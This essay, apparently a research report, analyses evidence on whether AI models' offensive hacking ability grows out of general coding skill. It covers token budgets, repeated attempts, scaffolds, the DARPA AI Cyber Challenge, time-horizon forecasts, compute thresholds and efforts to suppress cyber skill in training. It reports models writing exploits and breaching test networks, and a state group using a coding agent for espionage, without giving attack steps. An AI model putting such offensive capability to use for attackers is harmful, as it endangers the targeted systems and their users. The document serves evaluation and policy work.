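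OpenAI did run GPT-5.3-Codex on harder coding tests, with mixed results. It scored about five points higher than its predecessor on SWE-Lancer, less than half a point higher on SWE-Bench Pro, and about the same on an internal test in which models reproduce changes to a large OpenAI codebase. It was much better at using the command line. But OpenAI also changed much else about the model, and there is no evidence that the security training caused these improvements. GPT-5.5-Cyber would make a cleaner test. OpenAI says that it keeps GPT-5.5's general intelligence, but published only security scores for it in the June announcement.

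*Feyospace-v1* showed that coding practice doesn't automatically improve performance on CTFs, and security training probably doesn't automatically improve coding either. Practice at hiding from a monitoring tool, for example, is unlikely to help a model write a better database. Practice at patching is more likely to help, because a model that repairs a vulnerability has to understand what the program is for, remove the flaw and leave everything else working, as software engineers do with any other bug. Anthropic's small team trained Sonnet 4.5 to patch, so some of what the company counted as security training may have been coding practice too.

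## How much depends on the tools and computing budget around the model?

Security skill can come from the scaffold as well as from targeted training. A tester or attacker can add security tools, write expert instructions, or run the model many times and keep the best result. A general model can then look like a security specialist because an expert has already decided how it should search, as Fort partly did for the small models in his FreeBSD scanner. A model with poor tools or too few tokens may instead look less capable than it is.

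Some of this help gives the model security knowledge, but a larger token budget doesn't. If a model fails at a task but succeeds with more tokens and no other change, it already had the knowledge it needed.

### What a larger token budget buys

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, compared models with professional security experts. With 2 million tokens per task, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours, meaning it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take an expert that long. With 10 million tokens, this rose to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus seems to have rerun only the tasks the model had failed, so part of the gain may come from the second attempt.

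AISI found a similar effect on its own short tasks, using a stricter standard of 80% success. Its *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the best models' time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is rough because the longest task takes an expert about 12 hours. On "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a company network, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 2.5 million would have recorded no successes.

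These budgets are affordable. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs with a 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average and less than $60 at most. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) describes a hard exploit that GPT-5.2 produced in just over three hours, using 50 million tokens. That run cost about $50, or closer to $150 counting the other agents he ran in parallel.

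More tokens don't help every model. In AISI's tests with Irregular, models released before November 2025 mostly levelled off early, while newer ones could use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. The older models had similar scaffolds, so the ability to keep making progress seems to depend mainly on the model.

Even 100 million tokens may not be enough to show what a model can do. AISI expected performance on its ranges to keep improving beyond that limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) found that three of five models were still improving on "The Last Ones" at 100 million tokens. The other two had stopped improving, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low level and Mythos Preview near the top.

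#### Does hacking need more tokens than coding?

McFadyen and colleagues also tested software engineering, where extra tokens seemed to help much less than in hacking. Raising the budget from about 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro, while all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on AISI's CTF challenges.

This apparent difference between coding and hacking may come mostly from the budgets at which the comparison starts. Testers already give models large budgets on SWE-Bench Pro, so the published scores include the easy gains. When AISI raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance on software tasks rose by about 25%. Larger budgets also improved performance on difficult mathematics. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help whenever a task lets the model search, check its work and revise it,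 whatever the subject.

Unequal token budgets can therefore make hacking ability appear to lag behind coding ability. If a tester gives a model 16 million tokens to repair software and 2.5 million to break into it, the model will look worse at hacking even if it is equally good at both.

Attackers may also find it easier than defenders to check their work, because they can see whether an attack succeeded. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) replayed completed runs under lower spending limits. On Cybench, the set of CTF challenges, larger budgets generally led to more successes, though the gain varied widely between models. On BOTS v1, a defensive test, extra spending did not meaningfully improve results.

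### Many attempts at the same task

A tester can also spend a budget on many separate attempts. The score called pass@*k* counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has about a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of succeeding at least once in thirty attempts. It can therefore look quite capable if the tester reports only the best of the thirty.

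Real attempts aren't independent, because the model starts each one with the same knowledge. If it doesn't know a necessary technique, the thirtieth attempt will probably fail for the same reason as the first. The invented example below shows how much this matters. In each case, the model solves an average of 5 out of 100 tasks on the first attempt.

| The model's chance on each of 100 tasks | Solved in one attempt, on average | Solved within thirty attempts, on average |
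|---|---|---|
| 5% on every task | 5 | 79 |
| 50% on 10 tasks, 0% on the rest | 5 | 10 |
| 100% on 5 tasks, 0% on the rest | 5 | 5 |

An average success rate can't tell us which of these models we have. Only repeated attempts at each task can.

Some published results suggest that repeated attempts don't make up for missing skill. Cheng and colleagues gave each model eight attempts at each of 12 exploits on a new version of SCONE-Bench, the test based on cryptocurrency thefts, and only Mythos Preview succeeded at all 12. In Lee and Brumley's main ExploitBench tests, Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 18 flaws, typically in two runs out of three, so its results there weren't mainly luck.

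Repeated attempts also help more in some attacks than in others. Someone developing an exploit can fail thirty times on their own copy of the software without anyone noticing. Someone breaking into a company's network may alert the defenders on the first attempt, making every later attempt harder. A high pass@*k* on a simulated network therefore overstates the danger more than the same score on an exploit test.

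There is some evidence that newer models gain less from repeated attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that together used the same budget. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, the ten attempts together solved 72.0% of tasks and the single attempt solved 65.7%. The advantage shrank with newer models on all five benchmarks, and Claude Opus 4.6 did better on Terminal-Bench with one long attempt. But the comparison covers only six models and no cyber tests.

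### The same model in different general scaffolds

On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 achieved arbitrary code execution on one flaw, and only in OpenAI's own scaffold. This sounds like evidence for specialised tools, but the scaffold was Codex, the company's ordinary coding tool. (A scoreboard that Cheng and colleagues cited a week after Lee and Brumley's paper counts 2 of the 41 flaws.)

Codex didn't add much to what GPT-5.5 could do. In Lee and Brumley's plain scaffold, the model had already managed every step on that flaw except the last, which it completed with Codex. Codex cut the average cost of a run from $51 to $10, though. Mythos Preview's 18 successes all came in the plain scaffold, so the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of scaffold.

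A scaffold can also make a model look worse. When Lee and Brumley added automatic prompts to keep going or wrap up, Gemini 3.1 Pro built exploit primitives for 8 flaws, down from 16 without the prompts. But failed connections to the model were about three times as common with the prompts and cut many of those runs short, so the prompts may not explain the whole drop.

*Cyber Model Arena*, a larger comparison by the security company Wiz, covers 327 challenges in code, web services and cloud systems. All of its scaffolds are general, without special cyber tools. The simplest, ADK React, is a loop with a single command-line tool, and the others are the coding tools sold by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The comparison is a vendor's test, and it doesn't measure what a security-specific scaffold would add.

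| Model and scaffold | Overall | Code flaws | Web service flaws | Web CTFs | Cloud systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, simple loop | 42.0% | 14.3% | 77.2% | 29.9% | 46.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 59.3% | 36.3% | 76.5% | 67.8% | 56.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, simple loop | 77.2% | 65.8% | 85.8% | 74.7% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Google's Antigravity | 77.0% | 64.9% | 87.0% | 69.0% | 87.0% |

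Replacing the simple loop with a general coding scaffold raised Sonnet 5's overall score by 17 points but made almost no difference to Argon, the stronger model. Sonnet 5 gained the most on code flaws and web CTFs, and nothing on web services. The scaffold evidently lets Sonnet 5 use skills that it doesn't use in the simple loop.

The time limit may explain part of this gap. Wiz stops every run after 1,000 seconds, and Sonnet 5 took about three times as long per solved challenge in the simple loop as in Claude Code.

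### What specialised machinery added in the AI Cyber Challenge

The richest evidence on security-specific scaffolds comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the final in August 2025, systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours without human help, finding and patching flaws in real open-source projects. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's own account, reports that the systems had no internet access apart from approved models and other necessary services.

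In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), some of whom had competed in the final, analysed the code and results of all seven systems and found very different designs. Team Atlanta, which won, combined many independent methods, including eight patching agents, some built on off-the-shelf coding agents. Trail of Bits, which came second, had experts divide the work into small, fixed steps and deliberately used mid-tier models. Theori gave its models much more freedom and came third, only 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, and was ahead of it before penalties for wrong submissions. Expert-written workflows and freer agents therefore did about equally well, at least with the models of 2025.

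Zhang and colleagues tried simpler methods on the 63 planted flaws to find out what the tools around the models contributed. Plain fuzzing, with no language model, found 34. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed. Zhang and colleagues credit this mostly to the language models, which could work out complicated input formats and reason about recent changes to the code. Teams that added little except language models to basic fuzzing still found several of these flaws. Two teams built directed fuzzing, which steers a fuzzer towards suspicious code, but in the challenges based on recent changes it found nothing that the other teams missed.

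Patching allows a more direct comparison with a general scaffold. Given an input that triggered each flaw, Claude Code correctly patched 33 of the 63. A minimal agent built for patching patched 31. The seven competition systems together patched 16 flaws that neither Claude Code nor the minimal agent did, but failed to patch nine that at least one of those two agents fixed.

The specialised systems' clearest advantage was in checking their work. Human reviewers rejected 38% of the Claude Code patches that had passed every automatic test. Some stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did. The rejection rate was 46% for the minimal agent, and 16% and 21% for the two top-scoring systems. The more accurate systems tended to test each patch against several triggering inputs, fuzz the repaired program, or have a model review the patch. The comparison isn't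 entirely fair, because the teams could hold back patches they doubted. Still, this kind of checking seems worth building into a scaffold, and most of it is good software testing rather than specialist hacking knowledge.

The final scores are weaker evidence on this than they may seem. Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points and Trail of Bits 219.4, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to whether their systems kept running. One project needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably contributed to the collapse of two leading systems. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied only plain fuzzing and the simple patching methods would have finished in the top three.

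### Do newer models need less specialised help?

If hacking ability is a byproduct of general coding and agentic skill, experts should have to put less security knowledge into the scaffold as general models improve. The record mostly fits this prediction. By 2025, teams had spent two years building systems with dozens of components. By early 2026, Anthropic was finding serious flaws by giving a model ordinary tools and a one-paragraph request. Mythos Preview also exploited V8 without a special scaffold, and Argon did as well in a simple loop as in a full coding tool.

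Stronger models sometimes benefit more from help. In Lee and Brumley's tests, the automatic prompts helped GPT-5.5 much more than they helped weak models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, perhaps because encouragement only helps a model that already has some skill. Newer models also gain more from large token budgets. Expert instructions seem to be becoming less important, and computing time more important.

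This trend is an inference from tests with different tasks, models and budgets. I know of no published experiment that tests several generations of models on the same attacks, with and without a security-specific scaffold, at equal token budgets. Even a clear result would not establish the cause, because training a model on security tasks also gives it expertise that the scaffold would otherwise supply.

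Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5 would suit such an experiment because they code about equally well, but Mythos 5 is better at building exploits. If a scaffold with expert advice on exploitation closed the gap, Opus 5 was probably missing knowledge that someone can write down. If the gap remained, Mythos 5 must have something that is harder to supply through a scaffold, such as practice or a larger model's ability to keep track of details.

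## Can general trends be used to forecast cyber capability?

If hacking ability rises with general ability, planners could forecast it by extending the trend in past hacking scores, or from something easier to observe, such as progress in software engineering or the amount of computing used in training. Hacking and software skills have grown at similar rates, so a general trend is a reasonable guide to the rough pace, though not to when a model will reach a particular level. The trend known in early 2026 predicted that a model like Claude Mythos Preview would reliably handle hacking tasks of about 40 minutes, but it solved every task of over eight hours.

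### How testers estimate a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long people take, at which a model is expected to succeed at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%.

To estimate it, testers first time human experts on a set of tasks. METR uses over a hundred software tasks. The testers then give the same tasks to the model, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fit a curve that predicts the success rate from the logarithm of the task's length. If *t* is the length of a task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *a* is the steepness of the curve, then

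success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))).

Because of the logarithm, lengthening a task from 5 minutes to 10 minutes lowers the odds of success by the same factor as lengthening it from 5 hours to 10 hours. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 200 minutes and a steepness of 0.6. By this formula, it succeeds at 80% of 40-minute tasks, 50% of 200-minute tasks and 32% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 40 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon, so 80% horizons can't be compared with 50% horizons.

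Finally, the testers plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, a horizon of *H* today becomes *H* × 2^(*m*/*d*) after *m* months.

### Estimates for hacking and for software

In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025), the software engineer Sean Peters applied METR's method to hacking. The 552 tasks ranged from typing a short command to a CTF challenge that took the fastest human team 25 hours. Only the 40 tasks from Cybench had human times from real competitions, and Peters estimated the times for most of the others with help from AI. He could afford only one attempt per model at each task.

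In a later note, Peters listed these weaknesses and added that all the longer tasks were CTFs. The work led Peters to found Lyptus Research, whose 2026 study used ten professional security experts and 291 tasks. Both estimates come from the same line of work, and the later one has much better human timings.

| Estimate | Skill | Success rate and limit per attempt | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
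|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | Software | 50% | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Peters, July 2025 | Hacking | 50%; 15 or 25 uses of a tool on CTFs | 2019 to mid-2025 | About 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 50% and 80% | Up to November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | 80%; 2.5 million tokens | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
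| Lyptus, 2026 | Hacking | 50%; 2 million tokens | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Hacking | 50%; 2 million tokens | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR's data, AISI's calculation, 2026 | Software | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

Peters and Lyptus both start their trends in 2019, but Lyptus's long-run doubling time is nearly twice Peters's. The oldest models probably account for much of the difference. The Decoder reports that Lyptus gave GPT-2, from 2019, a horizon of 30 seconds. Peters found that the best models of mid-2025 had a horizon of six minutes. If horizons had doubled every five months from GPT-2 to those models, GPT-2's would have been about a thirtieth of a second. A trend that starts with GPT-2 therefore depends heavily on the estimate of its horizon, even though GPT-2's hacking ability doesn't matter to people planning for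 cyberattacks.

The estimates that start in 2024 are more useful and agree more closely. Even so, AISI's two figures give very different forecasts. Over two years, the horizon would grow eightfold with an 8-month doubling time and about 34-fold with a 4.7-month doubling time.

### What similar doubling times show

AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for hacking is close to the 4.2 months it calculated for software, as we would expect if both skills come from the same general progress. But two skills can grow at the same rate from very different levels. In 2025, the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes in Peters's hacking tests and about 60 minutes in METR's software tests. If horizons doubled every five months, hacking would have been about 17 months behind software.

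Some of that gap probably came from the people the models were compared with. Peters based human times on those of the fastest teams in international competitions, while METR timed ordinary professional developers. A task that takes a champion ten minutes might take a typical professional an hour, so times on the two scales are not directly comparable.

A later comparison uses a single model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its 50% horizon was about three hours in Lyptus's hacking tests and about 12 hours in METR's software tests, a fourfold gap compared with the earlier tenfold one. Hacking may have been catching up, or the gap may have narrowed because Lyptus had better human timings. The 95% confidence interval for the software figure runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the gap could be anything from less than twofold to more than twentyfold.

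Skills can grow at the same rate for different reasons. Peters thinks the hacking and software trends reflect the same improvements across the industry, such as larger models and better training. But, as with correlated scores, the trends would also match if developers gave each new generation of models more security training.

The similar growth rates for hacking and software skills are at least some evidence of a connection, because some other abilities of language models grow much more slowly. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff found that the length of the tasks models can complete without writing out their reasoning has doubled only about once a year.

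General capabilities and hacking ability both began improving faster in 2024, so a common cause seems likely. Epoch AI found that progress on its general capabilities index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's software horizon sped up by 40% that October. Lyptus's hacking trend also became steeper from 2024. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four general measures, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate for the common cause. But it also suits security exercises, so the timing is equally consistent with pure spillover and with spillover plus training.

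### A forecast for Mythos Preview

AISI's figures let us check how well somebody could have forecast Mythos Preview. AISI put the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. Mythos Preview came out about 6.3 months later, so the two doubling times that AISI had estimated by then predict

16 × 2^(6.3/4.7) ≈ 40 minutes, and

16 × 2^(6.3/8) ≈ 28 minutes.

AISI's test has six tasks that should take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time within the usual limit of 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five every time within that limit, and the sixth every time once AISI removed it. Getting from 16 minutes to eight hours takes 4.9 doublings, which at 4.7 months each would have taken 23 months, until about August 2027.

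#### Could the test be to blame?

Although there were only six tasks, luck is unlikely to explain the gap between the forecast and the result unless the real curve is much flatter than the one in the example above. On that curve, a model with an 80% horizon of 40 minutes succeeds at 32% of eight-hour tasks. If the tasks are independent, its chance of solving all six even once each is about one in a thousand.

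The small number of tasks makes it hard to say how far Mythos Preview exceeded the forecast. A model able to solve only 61% of all such tasks would get these six right about one time in twenty, so its true 80% horizon could be below eight hours. It could also be far above eight hours, because the longest task takes an expert only 12 hours and Mythos Preview didn't fail any of the long ones. AISI says its tasks aren't long enough to show where the newest models become unreliable.

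The human times could also be wrong. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. It has only a few human timings for the six longest. But the 40-minute forecast would be right only if the experts had overestimated the length of those tasks about twelvefold.

#### Was Sonnet 4.5 a poor starting point?

AISI fits its trend to the best model at each date, while the forecast starts from Sonnet 4.5, which may have been below the trend. If so, the forecast was too low from the start.

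For the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by April 2026 at AISI's faster rate, the best model of September 2025 would have needed a horizon of about 3.2 hours. That is 12 times Sonnet 4.5's, a lead of nearly 17 months at that rate. Sonnet 4.5 is unlikely to have been that far behind, since it had security training and had just beaten Anthropic's more expensive Opus 4.1 on two cyber benchmarks. A better starting point might have doubled the forecast, but the forecast would still have been far below the actual result.

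AISI's latest results are also for a newer version of Mythos Preview than the one it tested in April. Extending the forecast by a month to account for this raises it only from 40 minutes to about 47.

#### Did the trend break?

It did for these two models. AISI says it is unclear whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

The forecast failed even though the trend had looked solid. AISI had recalculated the doubling time with each model left out in turn, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which would have given forecasts of 38 to 46 minutes. This showed that no single past model determined the trend, but it couldn't show that the next model would follow it. That range of forecasts therefore badly understated the uncertainty about future models.

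Progress on particular kinds of task can be even more abrupt, and a smooth average trend can hide it. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that models scored near zero on its hardest challenges until mid-2025, then reached roughly 60% by late autumn. On the example curve, rising from 5% to 60% takes between five and six doublings, or more than two years at AISI's faster rate. Irregular's results come from different models and scaffolds, which may have made the change look sharper. But its hardest challenges require chaining several flaws together, the skill that matters most to an attacker, and small gains in reliability multiply across the chain.

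### Would software progress have predicted it better?

Instead of relying on the hacking trend, a forecaster could predict software skill and infer hacking skill from it, but software forecasts were also too low in early 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a forecast from 14 January, when the best model had a 50% horizon of about five hours on METR's software tasks. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for a faster recent trend and guessed 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative.

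So the surprise extended beyond hacking, as the byproduct claim predicts, though it may still have been larger in hacking. When AISI added Mythos Preview to METR's software data, the doubling time fell only from 4.2 months to 4. But a single model can't change a fitted trend very much, and METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models well.

Nobody seems to have published a forecast of hacking ability based on general scores early enough to check now. Epoch AI's two indexes allow a rough substitute. OpenAI's general score rose by 11 points between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A forecaster who knew that in advance and assumed the cyber score would rise by the same amount would have predicted 173 for Astra, close to the actual score of 171. But between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the cyber score had risen by about two and a half points for every general point, and extending that ratio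 would have given a forecast of about 190. The general score was therefore informative only with the right conversion rate, and a forecaster relying on the data available in April would probably have chosen the wrong one.

For a future model, this method also needs a forecast of the general score. It is most useful for an existing model that has general scores but no cyber test results, because then only the conversion from general to cyber scores is uncertain.

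### Forecasting after the tests run out

Newer models have made time horizons harder to estimate. AISI says that without its token limit, success rates are so high that it can't calculate a horizon. METR has the same trouble with software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities in its full title as also "getting harder to measure". METR's November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

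Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress remained exponential on some tasks, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff didn't consider any of the tests useful. Exploit development has a clear automatic check, so it should follow the faster trend for coding and mathematics. Deciding what a defender will notice, or which of a company's systems is worth attacking, depends more on judgement, so a forecast based on coding is less reliable for those skills.

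Testers of hacking ability now use harder simulated networks, which show whether a model can complete an attack but don't give a doubling time. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to one such result in December 2026 with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) says that two models had solved AISI's hardest range, which had no planted flaws. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports that one model broke in on every run, and that the NCSC considers cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier probably out of date.

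Using the trend to decide how often to reassess models is more modest than using it to predict when they will reach a given capability, and better supported. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, models can complete tasks about six times as long as a year-old assessment indicates, or nearly three times as long if it doubles every 8 months. At either rate, planners should repeat the assessment every few months.

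#### From test tasks to real attacks

Forecasting a test score is also easier than forecasting what attackers will do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that, at an 80% success rate, horizons inferred from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those from real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those from real work inside Google. Naam thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier.

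Hacking benchmarks have the same bias. But an attacker may be able to choose tasks that suit the model, which an employee usually can't. If one company's network is too messy, the attacker can try another.

Attackers can also use a model with a short horizon, because people can direct a long campaign made up of short tasks. Peters cites an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against roughly 30 targets. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. A few months earlier, the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes in Peters's tests. Anyone who expected such campaigns to start only when horizons reached several days would have predicted them far too late.

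### Why training compute seemed a good predictor

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. By a common rule of thumb, pre-training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the 10²⁶ threshold in some laws.

Compute appeals to forecasters and regulators because a developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's hacking ability until the model exists. The case for using it rests on scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably with more compute, data and parameters. However, Cisco's *Spotlight report* says that skill at specific tasks, including offensive security, emerges unevenly.

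Scaling laws most directly predict pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. To forecast hacking ability from compute, we therefore have to assume that more compute lowers loss, that lower loss improves general ability, and that better general ability improves hacking. The last assumption is the byproduct claim. Recent disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic cast doubt on the other two.

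#### The same loss, different abilities

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures and proposed that developers use them to limit how fast they advance. Anthropic's chief science officer replied the next month in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss is an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for such a limit, partly because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning.

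OpenAI's models illustrate the problem. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the following figures, with general ability measured on Anthropic's index.

| Model | Pre-training loss | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but is clearly less capable than o3. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

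Anthropic's figures contain a similar case for hacking. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, lists a loss of 0.250 for both Mythos Preview and Fable 5. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which was clearly better than Mythos Preview at building Firefox exploits. Loss did not reflect that difference, at least to three decimal places, so whatever improved the hacking probably came after pre-training.

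OpenAI's loss has also fallen faster without a matching speedup in measures of capability. METR found that the loss had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

#### Frontier models below 10²⁶ operations

Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan attributes recent growth in capability mainly to better algorithms and thinks a company could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any training run.

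Compute still matters. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress in AI software as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In that model, doubling research compute alone speeds up progress by about 37%, even if no single training run gets any bigger. Total compute might therefore help predict which companies will reach a new level of hacking ability first, even when the size of a single run doesn't.

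The contributions of algorithms and compute are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. A developer with a thousandth of Anthropic's compute might therefore gain very little from copying its methods.

Compute can also raise a model's ability after training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, describes models that keep improving when they get more compute per task than they ever had in training. Larger token budgets help a great deal in hacking, so a well-funded attacker could get more from a model than its training compute or a low-budget test would suggest.

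#### Compute thresholds as a warning of hacking ability

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which models count as frontier models. Kaplan's disclosure means that a model could be among the best in the world and still fall below that threshold. His "most" allows for exceptions, and Mythos Preview may be one. But a regulator who used the threshold to identify models with dangerous hacking ability would probably have missed at least some of them.

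机器之心 reports that since June 2026 Anthropic has called for a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations. That would cover more models, but as algorithms improved, increasingly capable models would fall below it. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell threefold each year, a tenfold lower threshold would offset about two years of progress. It would also cover many models that are poor at hacking, because it doesn't depend on whether a model had security training. Kaplan wants developers to rely more on tests of the finished model, and hacking is a good argument for that. A threshold could still help decide which models to test first.

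## Can cyber capability be held down without weakening coding?

If a coding model turns out to be good at hacking, its developer can reduce that skill so that the model can't write a working exploit for anyone. The developer can instead leave the skill in place and prevent most users from getting the model to write exploits.

A user who asks for an exploit and doesn't get one can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or has been blocked from using it. If somebody steals the model or gets around the block, a blocked skill becomes fully usable, while a skill the model never had is still missing. But blocking lets a developer restore the skill for defenders it trusts, which isn't possible if the model lacks it.

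### Leaving out the practice

The simplest way to lower cyber capability is to leave security exercises out of post-training, which seems to weaken coding only slightly. Anthropic says it trained Claude Opus 5 this way. The model codes about as well as Claude Fable 5 but was clearly worse than Mythos 5 at finishing exploits.

The difference soon disappeared, though. Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, two months after releasing Opus 5. Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, on every cyber test in the card.

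Something similar happened with Anthropic's cheaper models. Sonnet 5 could write good code but hardly exploit anything. Its successor, Sonnet 5.5, came out about three months later, and Anthropic considers its hacking ability comparable to that of Opus 5 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits*). Sonnet 5.5 costs 40% as much per token as Opus 5. It scored 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, an agentic coding test, where Sonnet 5 had scored 10.3%.

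These results don't prove that general progress alone closed the gap, because Anthropic may have put security exercises back into the training. If it didn't, leaving them out delayed strong exploitation skills by only a few months.

### The attempt to reduce the skill in Opus 4.7

Anthropic tried a more active approach with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. In the launch post, Anthropic says it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training, meaning it tried to lower them relative to the model's other skills. The post doesn't describe the method.

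The best evidence on whether it worked is a comparison with Opus 4.6. The following scores come from *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi's commentary on the system card.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproducing known flaws | 74% | 73% |
| Firefox 147: partial exploit | 22.8% | 45.2% |
| Firefox 147: working exploit | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Other skills improved over the same period. Anthropic calls Opus 4.7 a notable improvement in advanced software engineering, especially on the hardest tasks. It scored 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic Opus 4.7*. The Decoder reports that the score on a document reasoning test rose from 57.1% to 80.6%.

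The CyberGym result is what a successful reduction would look like. Coding improved while the cyber score didn't, even though Mythos Preview's 83% shows that a higher score was possible. But the share of attempts that produced a partial Firefox exploit doubled. If the reduction worked, it limited the model's ability to reproduce known flaws but not to carry out the early stages of exploitation, which matter more to an attacker. The difference in working exploits is too small to mean anything. If Anthropic made 250 attempts per model, as it did in later tests, one model succeeded three times and the other twice.

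We also don't know how Opus 4.7 would have scored without the reduction, and it might have produced many more exploits. As a rough outside comparison, Opus 4.7 reached exploit primitives on about as many V8 flaws in Lee and Brumley's tests as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month. So if Anthropic's method greatly reduced the model's ability to write exploits, it only brought the model down to about the level of a competitor.

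Any effect was also brief. Opus 4.8 came out about six weeks later and produced working Firefox exploits in 8.8% of attempts, although Anthropic says it trained that model without cyber tasks.

### Filtering what the model reads

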